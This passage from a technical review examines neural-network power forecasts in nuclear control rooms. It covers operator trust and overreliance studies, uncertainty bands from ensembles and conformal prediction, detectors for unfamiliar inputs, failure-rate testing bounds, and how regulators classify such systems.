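This evidence is the most relevant to a power forecast, because licensed operators changed reactor power and the researchers looked at their performance as well as their opinions. The task still differs from load following, because a research reactor does not have to meet a grid schedule and its staff can usually choose when to change power. The researchers also discussed using predictions at power stations to control the water level in a steam generator, where the level can at first move the opposite way from what an operator expects.

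The MIT researchers tried five displays with different combinations of present readings, rates of change and predictions, and came to expect the greatest benefit in manoeuvres that operators rarely perform. A neural network trained on plant records is likely to be least accurate in those manoeuvres. The physics-based analytical models that the researchers had recommended depend less on past examples, so their predictions might help a crew through a rare manoeuvre for which a network's predictions could be misleading.

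Operators may also benefit mainly from seeing how a reading has changed. In one experiment with a simulated power plant, people responded to faults faster when they could see data over time, whether or not they also saw predictions. *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2011) points out that operators usually have to work out the rate of change from a trend line, and tests displays that show it directly. A test of a power forecast therefore needs a comparison group with good trend displays. If that group saw only the current reading, the benefit of seeing the trend could be mistaken for a benefit of the forecast.

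People's preferences are not enough to show whether a display helps them. In an aviation experiment, 18 airline pilots estimated when a reading would reach its alert level. They preferred a dial that also showed the value expected five seconds later, but their measured performance did not support using it.

Predictive displays are common in research on remote driving, where they make up for the delay in the video signal. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* describes predictions that typically cover a few hundred milliseconds. A driver finds out almost at once whether such a prediction was right. An operator who previews a ten-minute load change has to wait ten minutes to find out, and by then may have made several other decisions based on the prediction.

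### Students who saw alarms before they happened

The most detailed measurements come from a chemical plant simulation. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues had 61 chemical engineering students monitor a column that separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. When a fault, such as a failing pump or a loss of cooling water, set off a series of alarms, the students had to choose the cause from a list as quickly and accurately as they could.

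Each student diagnosed three faults with an ordinary alarm display and three with a display that also listed alarms expected within seconds. The first fault in each set was unscored practice. The researchers randomized which display came first. They concealed the purpose of the study so that students would not try harder with the new display. Naming the correct fault scored 1, naming a different fault in the same part of the plant scored 0.5, and any other answer scored 0.

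| Students | Time without warnings | Time with warnings | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 61 | 144 s | 124 s | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 21 highest scorers | 131 s | 116 s | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 20 lowest scorers | 155 s | 143 s | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The warnings came 28 seconds before the alarms on average, and the students finished 20 seconds sooner, a statistically significant saving (p = 0.033). Their overall accuracy fell, but not significantly (p = 0.17). Nearly all of the drop came from the lowest scorers, who lost about 7 points over 40 diagnoses.

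With only 20 people and two scored faults per display, chance may explain part of that loss. The lowest-scoring students may also have settled on an answer before looking at enough evidence to rule out the alternatives. They clicked the mouse 3.8 times per fault with warnings and 5.75 times without them, though more of the clicks with warnings were on relevant variables. The strongest students also looked at less with warnings, but they knew enough to do well anyway.

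More than 77 percent of the students thought the warnings were helpful. The warnings did save time, but a student who diagnosed the wrong fault sooner would probably have found them helpful too.

Licensed operators know their plant far better than students know a simulated column, so they may behave more like the highest scorers. A load change is also planned, and the crew usually does not have to find a hidden fault. But if a forecast shows the reactor approaching a limit, the crew still has to work out why before correcting anything. If the cause is unevenly distributed xenon and the crew quickly corrects for a misplaced rod instead, it could make the imbalance worse.

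More recent experiments on AI advice also rely heavily on students. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), researchers split 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23 to work at a simulated formaldehyde plant. The groups had different levels of support, and only one had an AI system. This design is useful because a new AI tool often arrives with better alarms and on-screen procedures, which can improve performance by themselves.

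Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) studied how AI support affects the body, using data from 41 people with and without it. They recorded heart rate, temperature, sweat-related changes in the skin, and pupil size. Such signals can reveal strain that people do not mention in a questionnaire. But they are difficult to interpret on their own, because an operator whose workload has fallen may be getting good help from the AI or may have stopped checking its output.

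### What licensed crews thought

The Idaho work by Ulrich and colleagues involved three licensed crews from one nuclear plant and a full-scale simulator of its control room. Their support system covered the equipment that cleans the reactor's cooling water and adjusts its boron, and a later version covered the turbine controls. The system highlights equipment that may be faulty, and the cooling-water version also brings up the relevant procedure. It was built to find faults, and the crews did not use it to forecast power.

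In one scenario, a small leak began while the simulated plant was at full power. The software detected it within 18 seconds, whereas the ordinary alarms would have taken 26 minutes. These times measure the software's performance, not the crew's. The software also could not distinguish a broken pipe from a blocked one, so the operators still had to work out which had occurred.

In another scenario, a pump seal leaked too slowly to trigger any alarm. With the software's prompt, the crew identified the leak within two minutes. No crew faced the same leak without the software, so the time saved is unknown, but it might well have been long because there was no alarm.

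Ulrich and colleagues relied mainly on discussion because licensed operators are too scarce and expensive to test in the numbers needed for reliable performance statistics. The crews liked the early diagnosis. They were willing to have a computer display procedures and fill in plant readings, but did not want it to act without their permission.

They also worried about tunnel vision. In the leak scenario, the display highlighted components that might be faulty, and the operators thought this could distract from the more important clue, reduced flow. Highlighting the wrong component would make things worse. The researchers responded that operators can dismiss a warning and can see the component among its neighbours on the screen. These features are sensible, but the study did not measure whether a crew would use them after a wrong diagnosis.

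Idaho National Laboratory measured the performance of one three-person crew during turbine start-ups in August 2017. The crew finished several minutes faster with a digital control system than with the old analogue one. The comparison did not involve forecasts, and one crew is too few to separate the new system's effect from the effect of practice.

Another Idaho National Laboratory study came close to testing load changes. Two retired, formerly licensed operators worked through 15 scenarios on a simulated plant. In the normal scenarios, they switched the plant from sending all its steam to the turbine to sending some of its heat elsewhere, and in others they dealt with faults. A power forecast could be added to scenarios like these without building a new simulator.

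In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure trust, workload and usability when a neural network recommends responses to possible failures to power grid operators. They tried it with one pilot participant, which is enough to find problems with the screen but not to estimate an effect.

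In October 2026, Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported that the AI company Nuclearn would use simulators made by GSE Solutions to develop decision support for operators. The announcement includes no results from tests with crews. The retired operators in Idaho used a modified GSE simulator, so the partners have suitable equipment for such tests.

### When the forecast is wrong

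The main objection to showing operators a forecast is that they may come to depend on it. A crew that has seen hundreds of good forecasts has little reason to check the next one against the instruments. Making the network more accurate does not necessarily solve this, as an invented example shows:

| | Early version | Improved version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Badly wrong forecasts | 50 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
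| Share that operators catch | 90 percent | 30 percent |
| Wrong forecasts that operators follow | 5 in 1,000 | 7 in 1,000 |

The improved network makes a fifth as many bad forecasts, but the crew follows more of them because it has become less careful. It is unknown whether real operators would relax this much, as no one seems to have measured how often reactor crews follow a wrong power forecast. The weaker students became less accurate in the alarm experiment, which is a warning sign, but that experiment did not measure this effect because its warnings were early rather than false.

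*Understanding Is Key* reviews earlier research on other kinds of automation and reports that people tend to work manually when they trust their own ability more than the machine's. In experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, however, participants turned to unreliable automation during faults they could not manage by hand. If reactor operators behave similarly, they will rely on a forecast most when the plant is in an unusual state, which is when a network trained on routine operation may be least accurate. The same review notes that an overloaded operator is likely to abandon automation after an error that creates more work. A crew could therefore go from trusting the forecast too much to trusting it too little in a single shift.

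One remedy is to keep the worst forecasts off the screen, as the model in *Two-stage prediction model of nuclear power plant parameter trends* (Jung, Bae and Lee, 2024) is designed to do. This reduces the number of errors that operators have to catch. But operators may then assume that any forecast they see is safe, so the filter is worth testing with people as well as with data.

Another remedy is to display how reliable the system is. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* compared two interfaces for partly automated cars. Drivers with the richer interface gained more trust between two drives, with a median increase of 1 point compared with 0 for the other group. They also reported a higher mental workload, 21.6 compared with 16.2. More trust is an improvement only if the automation is reliable. In a control room, operators' trust should match the accuracy of each forecast, which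 an average trust score does not measure. The extra workload is also a drawback for a crew already watching rods, boron and the axial power difference.

Operators could also learn in advance how the model tends to fail. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants played naval commanders looking for mines in sonar images with the help of an automated detector. The researchers showed them examples of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and varied how often the detector raised false alarms. A reactor crew could have a similar briefing. This would be more useful than a general warning that the model is sometimes wrong, because an operator who knows that a network usually predicts too little power near the top of its range, as the Missouri network must at full power, can allow for it.

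Explanations might help operators judge an individual forecast. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers studies in which automated systems reveal more of their reasoning. In about a third of them, people responded to a system's proposals, for example by choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles or accepting advice on air traffic. Those tasks resemble choosing between control rod plans, though a mistake in a laboratory has little consequence for the participant.

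The Idaho crews also wanted to see how the software reached its diagnosis, which was feasible because it used logic similar to an operator's own. An operator cannot follow a neural network's weights in the same way. A simple substitute would be to draw the point kinetics forecast on the same chart as the network's. If the two curves differ by several points, the operator has a specific reason to stop and check. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both forecasts may share a faulty input.

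### Keeping the operator's own judgment

Skill loss would take longer to appear than a wrong decision. If MIT's researchers were right that operators control a reactor by maintaining a mental model, then a display that predicts for them removes some of the practice that keeps the model accurate. French crews would still make many load changes, but they could make them all without predicting the outcome themselves. To measure the effect, a plant could switch the display off after six months and compare the crew with one that had never used it. No such result is available for power forecasts.

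Asking for the operator's own estimate first might prevent some of this loss. The operator enters a number, such as 79 percent in six minutes, and the screen then shows the network's band of 78.8 to 81.6 percent. This gives the operator practice in predicting and would make a disagreement of several points hard to overlook. Entering the estimate takes a few seconds, which the operator can spare before a planned change but perhaps not during a disturbance. No experiment has tested whether reactor operators would keep making honest estimates or start typing in the scheduled power to get past the question.

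The operators' estimates would also provide a baseline for judging the models. The tests at Rolla, Idaho State and Purdue did not compare their models with an experienced operator's guess, which plants can already use. If operators are usually within 1 point, a network with an average error of 2 points would help them little on routine changes, even if it is more accurate than a simple formula.

Instructors could also train crews with deliberate errors, by inserting a wrong forecast into a simulator session and seeing whether the crew notices. Researchers have already put licensed operators through simulator scenarios in which some indicators were deliberately inaccurate, so the method is practical. Instructors would have to vary the errors, because a crew that has only seen forecasts jump to absurd values may not notice one that drifts slowly from the truth, as the simulated xenon forecasts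 did in the Framatome work.

A convincing experiment would need many more crews than the Idaho studies had. Suppose each crew carries out load changes on a full-scale simulator, and one forecast is so wrong that relying on it would take the core past a limit. If three crews take part and all of them catch the error, the true rate of missing it could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If all the crews catch it, this upper limit falls to 22 percent with twelve crews and 5 percent with 59. Testing the same crews repeatedly would require fewer crews, but a crew that has just caught one wrong forecast will check the next one much more closely.

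## Measuring uncertainty and recognising unfamiliar conditions

An average error can hide rare large errors, so an operator about to move a control rod also needs to know how far to trust the current forecast. Theos and colleagues therefore include uncertainty estimates among their requirements for a reactor's digital twin.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) trace a network's uncertainty to noisy data, gaps in the data, use beyond the range of the data, an unsuitable network design and randomness in training. They note that these causes are usually too entangled to measure separately, so the available methods estimate their combined effect.

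### Repeating the prediction with different networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks toward the same answer where training data are plentiful, but their answers can spread apart where data are scarce.

In a deep ensemble, each network m gives a prediction μₘ and also a variance σₘ², which estimates the noise in the data. The combined variance is

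σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)²

where M is the number of networks and μ is their average prediction. More training data can shrink the second term, the spread between networks, but not the first.

Suppose five networks predict that power will reach 79.6, 80.0, 80.1, 80.4 and 80.9 percent, and each estimates the noise at 0.5 points. The average is 80.2 and the spread is 0.43 points. The combined standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.19) = 0.66, so a 95 percent band runs from about 78.9 to 81.5. For an unfamiliar manoeuvre, the same networks might predict 74, 79, 80, 83 and 85. The average is still 80.2, so a screen showing only the average would look the same, but the spread is 3.8 points.

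A small spread between the networks' predictions can be misleading, because all the networks share their training data. If a simulation overestimates a rod's worth by a quarter, as the one at Idaho State did, five networks trained on it will agree closely and all be wrong. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) cautions that it is not always clear when an ensemble gives reliable uncertainty estimates. Varying their inputs can make the networks less alike. At the Pavia reactor, Riva and colleagues recommend training several networks on a few sensors each instead of one network on all of them. A faulty thermometer should then disturb only some of the predictions.

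Monte Carlo dropout produces a range of predictions from a single network. At each training step, the program switches off a random share of the hidden units to discourage overfitting. It does the same during prediction, running the same input many times with different units switched off. *A Fuzzy Reinforcement LSTM-based Long-term Prediction Model for Fault Conditions* (2024) uses 100 runs to get an average and an interval for each forecast of a plant fault.

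Dropout takes little computation, but the spread of its predictions depends on the size of the network and the share of units that the program switches off, as well as on the data. The toy network with two hidden units is an extreme case. Without its second unit, it would predict 93.5 percent power instead of 78.4, but this difference gives no information about the reactor.

Dropout approximates a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. The engineer starts with a broad range for every weight, and the training data narrow it. Calculating the resulting distribution of weights exactly is impossible for a network of useful size, so some methods fit a simpler distribution, while others add random noise to the training steps and save many versions of the network.

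The Gaussian process that estimates the multiplication factor at PUR-1 also gives an uncertainty for each estimate. With one noise-free training case, the standard deviation at a new point is √(1 − s²) times its maximum, where s is the similarity between the new point and the training case. With the similarities from the PUR-1 example, the standard deviation is 20 percent of its maximum for a rod 1 centimetre from the known position and 99 percent for a rod 10 centimetres away. Similarity is calculated only from the inputs the model receives. If xenon is not among them, a xenon level absent from the training data does not raise the uncertainty.

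### Different methods, different bands

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data for which they knew the true uncertainty. The noise was ten times larger in the middle of the range than at the edges. The deep ensemble's band followed this pattern closely. Dropout and the Gaussian process gave bands of nearly constant width, too wide at the edges and too narrow in the middle, where a warning was most necessary. (The Gaussian process could hardly have done otherwise, because the researchers had set it to assume constant noise.)

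They also used measurements from SAFARI-1, the South African research reactor, where staff irradiate copper wires along the fuel assemblies to measure how neutrons are distributed over the height of the core. The measurements have a statistical error of around 7 percent, and the control rod positions in the data cover only about 100 of a possible 600 millimetres. The ensemble gave the narrowest 95 percent bands, followed by the Bayesian network and then dropout. *Quantification of Deep Neural Network Prediction Uncertainties for VVUQ* (Yaseen and Wu, 2022) had compared the same three methods on simulated fuel and coolant data, and the bands differed there too.

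Wu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may underestimate uncertainty where the data vary a lot, and that dropout may overestimate it where they are stable. But they do not report coverage, the share of measurements that fall inside each band. The ensemble's narrow band is the best of the three if it contains 95 percent of the measurements, but dangerous if it contains only 80 percent. Anyone with the SAFARI-1 data could calculate the coverage.

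### A band from 542 past errors

Conformal prediction does this counting in advance. It uses a model's past errors to set the width of the band and, as *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) explains, it assumes nothing about the form of the model or the distribution of the data. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Train the network on one set of cases.
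2. Run it on n other cases, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the share α of future cases that may fall outside the band, and calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. Add the k-th smallest error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the band.

With 542 calibration cases and a 95 percent band, k is 0.95 × 543 = 515.85, rounded up to 516. A new case's error could fall in any of 543 places among the 542 sorted errors: below the smallest, between two neighbours or above the largest. If the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, each place is equally likely. The chance that its error is no larger than the 516th is therefore 516/543, or 95.03 percent.

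For a 90 percent band, k is 489. Suppose the 489th smallest error is 1.4 points and the 516th, used for a 95 percent band, is 1.9. For the crew raising power to 80 percent with a limit of 82, a forecast of 80.2 then has a 90 percent band from 78.8 to 81.6 and a 95 percent band from 78.3 to 82.1. Only the 95 percent band crosses the limit, so the screen should state which level it shows. A 99.9 percent band would need the 543rd smallest error, but there are only 542 errors. That level requires at least 999 calibration cases.

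The Missouri researchers had 542 logged changes, but their network's errors on those changes are unsuitable for calibrating the uncertainty band. The data leakage probably made these errors smaller than errors on new changes would be, so the band would be too narrow.

In this version, every forecast gets a band of the same width. A refinement is to train a second model to estimate the likely size of the error in each case, then rank the errors after dividing each by its estimate. If the k-th ranked ratio is 2, a forecast for a steady reactor with an expected error of 0.3 points gets a band of ±0.6, and one for a fast power change with an expected error of 1.5 points gets ±3. In Wu and colleagues' artificial test, this worked well when the second model was a set of decision trees, but poorly when it was a neural network, which estimated the errors badly.

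### Where the guarantee weakens

The 95 percent is an average over all cases. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) notes that the method does not guarantee this coverage for each input. Suppose 900 of 1,000 forecasts are for steady operation, and the band contains the true power in 99 percent of them. The overall figure is still 95 percent if the band contains the true power in only 59 percent of the 100 forecasts made during power changes. A crew that looks at forecasts mainly during power changes would be badly misled. Calibrating on power changes alone solves this but leaves fewer cases for calibration.

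The calculation also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their statistics. Successive readings from a plant are not exchangeable, because a forecast that is 1 point too high at 10:00 will probably also be too high at 10:01. If engineers calibrate on 542 successive one-minute readings, they have nine hours of data and perhaps two manoeuvres, so the band reflects how the network performed on those two.

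It is safer to count each manoeuvre once and record its largest error. A band based on these errors should contain the whole course of power in 95 percent of manoeuvres. This method needs at least 19 manoeuvres, and with exactly 19, the largest error among them sets the width of the band. Manoeuvres are not quite independent when a French crew starts one before the xenon from the last has settled, so it is better to choose them from different weeks and different parts of the fuel cycle.

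Changes to the plant are a bigger problem for estimating uncertainty. After the power sensor at IEA-R1 was rescaled, for example, past errors could no longer be used to predict new ones.

Engineers can detect a change in conditions by counting how often the measured power falls outside the predicted band. If a 95 percent band is correct, four or more misses in 20 independent manoeuvres would happen only 1.6 percent of the time. That many misses would give engineers good reason to withdraw the band and look for the cause. But this check works only after several forecasts have gone wrong.

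### Inputs unlike the training data

It would be better to detect inputs from unfamiliar conditions, which engineers call out-of-distribution data, before the forecast appears. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) treat detecting such data as part of the case that an autonomous system is safe.

The simplest test for unfamiliar conditions checks whether each input lies within its range in the training data, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of inputs. For example, a French reactor can run at 30 percent power early in its fuel cycle. Late in the cycle, it runs with very little boron in the water and may no longer be allowed to reduce power that far. A reading of 30 percent power with almost no boron would therefore pass both range checks, although no training example resembles it. Measuring the distance to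 the nearest training examples, with all inputs on comparable scales, would detect this combination.

Another approach raises an alarm when the spread of predictions from an ensemble or dropout exceeds a threshold. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, tested this on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. In the simulated accidents, one of the two main pumps slows down. The networks are virtual sensors that estimate the highest fuel temperature, which no instrument measures, from 12 other quantities.

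The researchers first set the alarm threshold at the level that 99 percent of the training data stayed below. They set the limit for a bad estimate the same way, using the errors on the training data.

| Network and source of the spread | Thresholds | Bad estimates missed | Good estimates flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward, dropout | From training data | 125 of 6,376 (2.0%) | 197 of 4,295 (4.6%) |
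| Feedforward, Bayesian sampling | From training data | 150 of 7,353 (2.0%) | 54 of 3,318 (1.6%) |
| Recurrent, ensemble of ten | From training data | 978 of 8,129 (12.0%) | 459 of 3,449 (13.3%) |
| Recurrent, ensemble of ten | Tuned on the test data | 3 of 5,805 (0.05%) | 86 of 5,773 (1.5%) |

The researchers chose both thresholds by trying out values on the same test data that gave the almost perfect results in the last row. Tuning also changed the definition of a bad estimate, which is why the number of bad estimates fell from 8,129 to 5,805. The thresholds would need to be tested on new accidents before anyone could rely on these figures.

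The 2.0 percent for dropout combines results from three parts of the test data. In one part, the accidents closely resembled those in training, and the detector missed all 79 bad estimates. These errors were below 5 °C, so none was disastrous. Most of the detector's successes came from accidents that were easy to recognize because, unlike in training, the second pump did not speed up to compensate. This kind of detector can therefore warn of unfamiliar conditions, but it may not help with ordinary errors in familiar ones.

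The counts also make the evidence look larger than it is, because the 10,671 estimates in each of the first two rows come from successive moments in only 13 simulated accidents.

An alarm that responds to single readings can also flicker on and off. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* uses a running sum to gather evidence over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ − δ)

Here Mₜ is a score that is high when recent inputs look unfamiliar, and δ is an allowance that keeps the sum S near zero in normal conditions. Suppose δ is 1 and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 5. A single reading with a score of 4 raises S from zero to 3, and S falls back towards zero over the next readings. A lasting shift to a score of 2 adds 1 at every step and sets off the alarm at the sixth. If readings come once a minute, the alarm takes six minutes, which is a long time during a ten-minute power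 change. The threshold should therefore depend on how quickly a bad forecast could cause trouble.

None of these detectors would have flagged the rescaled sensor at IEA-R1. The network predicted that sensor's reading rather than taking it as an input, so its inputs looked normal. Only a comparison between predictions and measurements could reveal the rescaling.

### The discrepancy checker

Researchers at North Carolina State University built such a comparison into their Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system, or NAMAC, which recommends actions to operators. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes the first version, which also deals with a pump failure at the simulated Idaho reactor. One network estimates the current fuel temperature, and another predicts the highest temperature each possible response would lead to. The system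 recommends the response with the largest safety margin. After the operator acts, a discrepancy checker compares the predicted temperature with the estimated one. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the checker shuts the reactor down.

In the main test, one pump slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. The system recommended running the other pump at its maximum speed and predicted a peak temperature of 664.1 °C. The simulated peak was 655.5 °C, below the safety limit of 685 °C. Without action, it would have been 698.8 °C. When the pump slowed down faster than in the training data, the system classified some unsafe outcomes as safe.

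The developers left the checker out of that last test. They write that it would detect the anomaly and call for a shutdown. This is plausible, but the test does not show how many of the wrong predictions the checker would catch or how quickly. In a later version, the checker compares predictions at fixed times after the action and allows a discrepancy of 10 percent, which the developers chose for demonstration.

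The checker has a weakness in this application, because the fuel temperature it compares with the prediction is itself a network's estimate. If both networks are wrong in the same direction, the checker misses the error. A checker for power forecasts would be more reliable, since instruments measure power directly, but a 10 percent limit would be far too loose. In a change from 70 to 80 percent power, the forecast could be off by most of the planned change without triggering the checker. The conformal band would be a more sensible limit.

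An automatic shutdown is also a drastic response to a bad forecast during a routine load change. If the power is safe and merely differs from the prediction, withdrawing the forecast is enough. *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* (Athe, Lin and Dinh, 2024) explores a checker that would alert the operator in situations outside NAMAC's scope. It is based on a generative transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, and would need its own test for conditions unfamiliar to it.

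### What to show when the network is out of its depth

Once a detector has raised an alarm, the system should take the network's forecast off the screen, use a physics model if one is valid, and give the operator the reason. A set of rules for a load change might look like this:

| Finding | What the screen shows | Message to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An input is missing or faulty | Physics forecast, if it does not need that input | "Steam flow signal lost. Network forecast withdrawn." |
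| The planned change is unlike the training data | Physics forecast with a wider band | "No past changes at this power with boron this low." |
| The network and the physics model differ by more than their bands allow | Both curves, marked as unreliable | "Forecasts disagree by 4 points. Check rod positions and boron." |
| Too many recent forecasts fell outside the band | No network forecast until engineers have recalibrated it | "4 of the last 20 forecasts missed." |
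| No valid model | Measured power only | "No forecast available." |

The system can apply the second rule before the manoeuvre starts, because the planned rod movements, boron changes and turbine load are already known. If no network forecast will be available, the crew learns this during its briefing, which is much better than losing the forecast halfway through. After withdrawing a forecast, the system should wait for several minutes of familiar readings before restoring it, or the display will keep switching between models.

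The physics model can serve as a fallback only within its own limits. Point kinetics, for example, can forecast total power for the next few minutes but not the axial power difference. A physics model also can't serve as a fallback when its forecast uses the same faulty rod indicator as the network.

Withholding too many forecasts is also a problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 forecasts are bad, and a detector has the same error rates as dropout in the pump tests, missing 2.0 percent of bad forecasts and falsely flagging 4.6 percent of good ones. It would catch about 10 bad forecasts but also withhold about 45 good ones, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false. This is tolerable if a decent physics forecast appears instead, but if the screen goes blank each time, operators may well ask for the detector to be switched off.

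### What a run without failures proves

All these safeguards need tests, and the number of tests limits what anyone can claim. Engineers must first define a failure, for example a forecast that misses by more than 3 points without any warning on the screen. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

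(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 542 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.55 percent, or about 1 in 180. The real rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show it. Missouri's best classifier put about 17 of the 542 changes in the wrong power band. Counting those as failures raises the upper bound to about 4.7 percent, assuming independent tests and no data leakage.

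Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests without a failure, or about 47,400 tests if one fails. A reactor that made two deep power reductions and two returns to full power every day would take more than 20 years to provide the 29,956 tests. At the rate recorded in the Missouri logs, 542 usable changes in two years, it would take over a century. Several similar reactors could share the work, but each retraining produces a new network, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

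The tests must also reflect real operating conditions. Suppose 1 percent of manoeuvres take place near the end of a fuel cycle and the network fails in all of them. If engineers test only in the first months of the cycle, they could run 30,000 tests without a failure even though the true failure rate is 1 in 100.

The simplified simulation in the Framatome work runs a day of load following in a third of a second, so it could test the network on 30,000 days in less than three hours. These tests are well worth running because they can find failures in rare combinations of events that no crew would try on purpose. But a successful test shows only that the network agreed with the simulation. To extend the claim to the plant, engineers must use plant data to show how often the plant and the simulation differ seriously. If 542 comparisons reveal no serious difference, the rate of such differences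 could still be as high as 0.55 percent, so the 30,000 simulated tests would do little to lower the overall bound on the network's failure rate in the plant.

Multiplying the network's failure rate by the detector's miss rate can understate how often bad estimates go undetected. If the network fails at most 0.55 percent of the time and the detector misses 2 percent of failures, the product is at most 1.1 in 10,000. However, the 2 percent was measured on a mix of cases dominated by unusual accidents. In the familiar conditions that make up most of a plant's life, the same detector missed every bad estimate, so the upper limit on undetected failures there is still 0.55 percent.

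Physical bounds limit the size of an error instead of its frequency. In the earlier example, the reactor is at 60 percent power, and each additional 1 percent of power cancels 2 cents of reactivity. If engineers are sure that a rod withdrawal is worth between 8 and 12 cents, power must settle between 64 and 66 percent. The system can reject any network forecast outside that range, and a forecast inside it can be wrong by at most 2 points, however unusual the input. This limit depends on the rod worth, the heat feedback and the steady steam flow, which engineers can measure and check separately. The range must be wide enough to be certain of containing the true power, so where xenon or the steam side is poorly known, it may be too wide to exclude many forecasts.

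The remaining option is to use the network for a task where a failure rate of 1 in 180 is acceptable. In the Framatome planning method, the full simulation checks the network's plans before anyone uses them, so a bad forecast mostly wastes computing time. Occasional failures are also acceptable in a display that helps a crew compare plans, provided an independent system protects the reactor and the crew keeps checking the instruments. If the crew relies on the forecast to decide how close to a limit it can go, the failure rate must be much lower, and a few hundred tests are too few to show that it is.

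## What regulators require before a control room uses such a model

Nuclear regulators set requirements according to the function a system performs, so how rarely a network may fail depends on how its output is used. The same network may need little more than routine software checks as a planning aid but be nearly impossible to justify in the shutdown system. As of December 2026, the regulators in Canada, the UK and the US appear to have no rules written specifically for neural networks in control rooms. A plant that wants to use one has to work out which existing rules apply and what to do where they fit badly.

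### The same network in different jobs

The international standard IEC 61226 sorts plant functions by their importance to safety. Category A functions, such as shutting the reactor down when power rises too high, play the main role in preventing a fault from becoming a serious accident. Category B functions support them, category C functions contribute indirectly to safety, and the rest are unclassified.

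The category determines how engineers must write and test the software. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC, lists the relevant standards. IEC 60880 covers software for category A, and IEC 62138 covers categories B and C. The US mainly distinguishes safety-related equipment from other equipment, and uses IEEE 603 for safety systems and IEEE 7-4.3.2 for their computers.

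Suppose a network predicts that power will settle at 80 percent when it will actually settle at 84, and the crew has set itself a limit of 82.

| Job | What the error could cause | Likely class | What mainly applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline planning aid | The full simulation rejects the plan, and engineers lose some time | Unclassified | The plant's own software procedures, a check of every result |
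| Advisory display | The crew passes 82 percent before noticing | Unclassified or C | Control of plant changes, separation from safety systems, control-room standards |
| Automatic control | The controller keeps withdrawing rods until a conventional limit stops it | Often B or C | IEC 62138, analysis of what a faulty controller could do |
| Automatic protection | If power is heading for a dangerous level, the reactor stays running unless another channel acts | A, or safety-related | IEC 60880, IEEE 603, IEEE 7-4.3.2 |

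The planning aid is the easiest to justify because its output is checked before anyone acts on it. But if engineers use the network to set the plant's operating limits, or stop running the full simulation because the two nearly always match, the network's output becomes part of the safety analysis and needs the same quality assurance. The three regulators warn that although people have time to check the output of an AI tool that helps design or maintain safety systems, an unnoticed error could still affect safety significantly.

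The risk of an advisory display is harder to classify. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by Adelard, a consultancy working for ONR, rates systems by how much they do on their own. Advisory systems get a "low" rating, with the caution that one that misled operators about critical decisions could still pose a high risk. In a second table, which rates the consequences of failure, a system with a minor effect on safety functions is low risk if its failures are easy to detect and medium risk if they are not.

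A forecast of 300 percent power would be obviously wrong, but one that is 4 percentage points too low looks normal until the power passes it. Instruments measure power directly, so a ten-minute forecast can mislead a crew for ten minutes at most. But a wrong forecast of the xenon in one layer of the core could go unnoticed for hours.

CNSC, ONR and NRC also distinguish AI systems whose output people can check before acting from those whose output they cannot check in time. A French crew with 20 minutes' notice can check a planned change against a second calculation. If the same model updates its predictions every few seconds while the rods are moving, the crew has little time to check them, so the model needs stronger supporting evidence.

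An unclassified tool can also affect safety indirectly. The regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than it should. A power forecast could have a similar effect. If a plant makes 300 load changes a year and a misleading forecast leads to an automatic shutdown in one of every 600, it has one extra shutdown every two years. The protection system may work each time, but a plant should not rely on it to correct routine mistakes.

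When a network controls a reactor automatically, engineers usually restrict it with simpler equipment. A conventional program can limit how far and how fast the network may move a rod, so engineers only have to show that every movement within those limits is safe, not that the network is always right. The remote control tests at Purdue's reactor used this kind of arrangement, in which the reactor's own safety systems could override the learning model.

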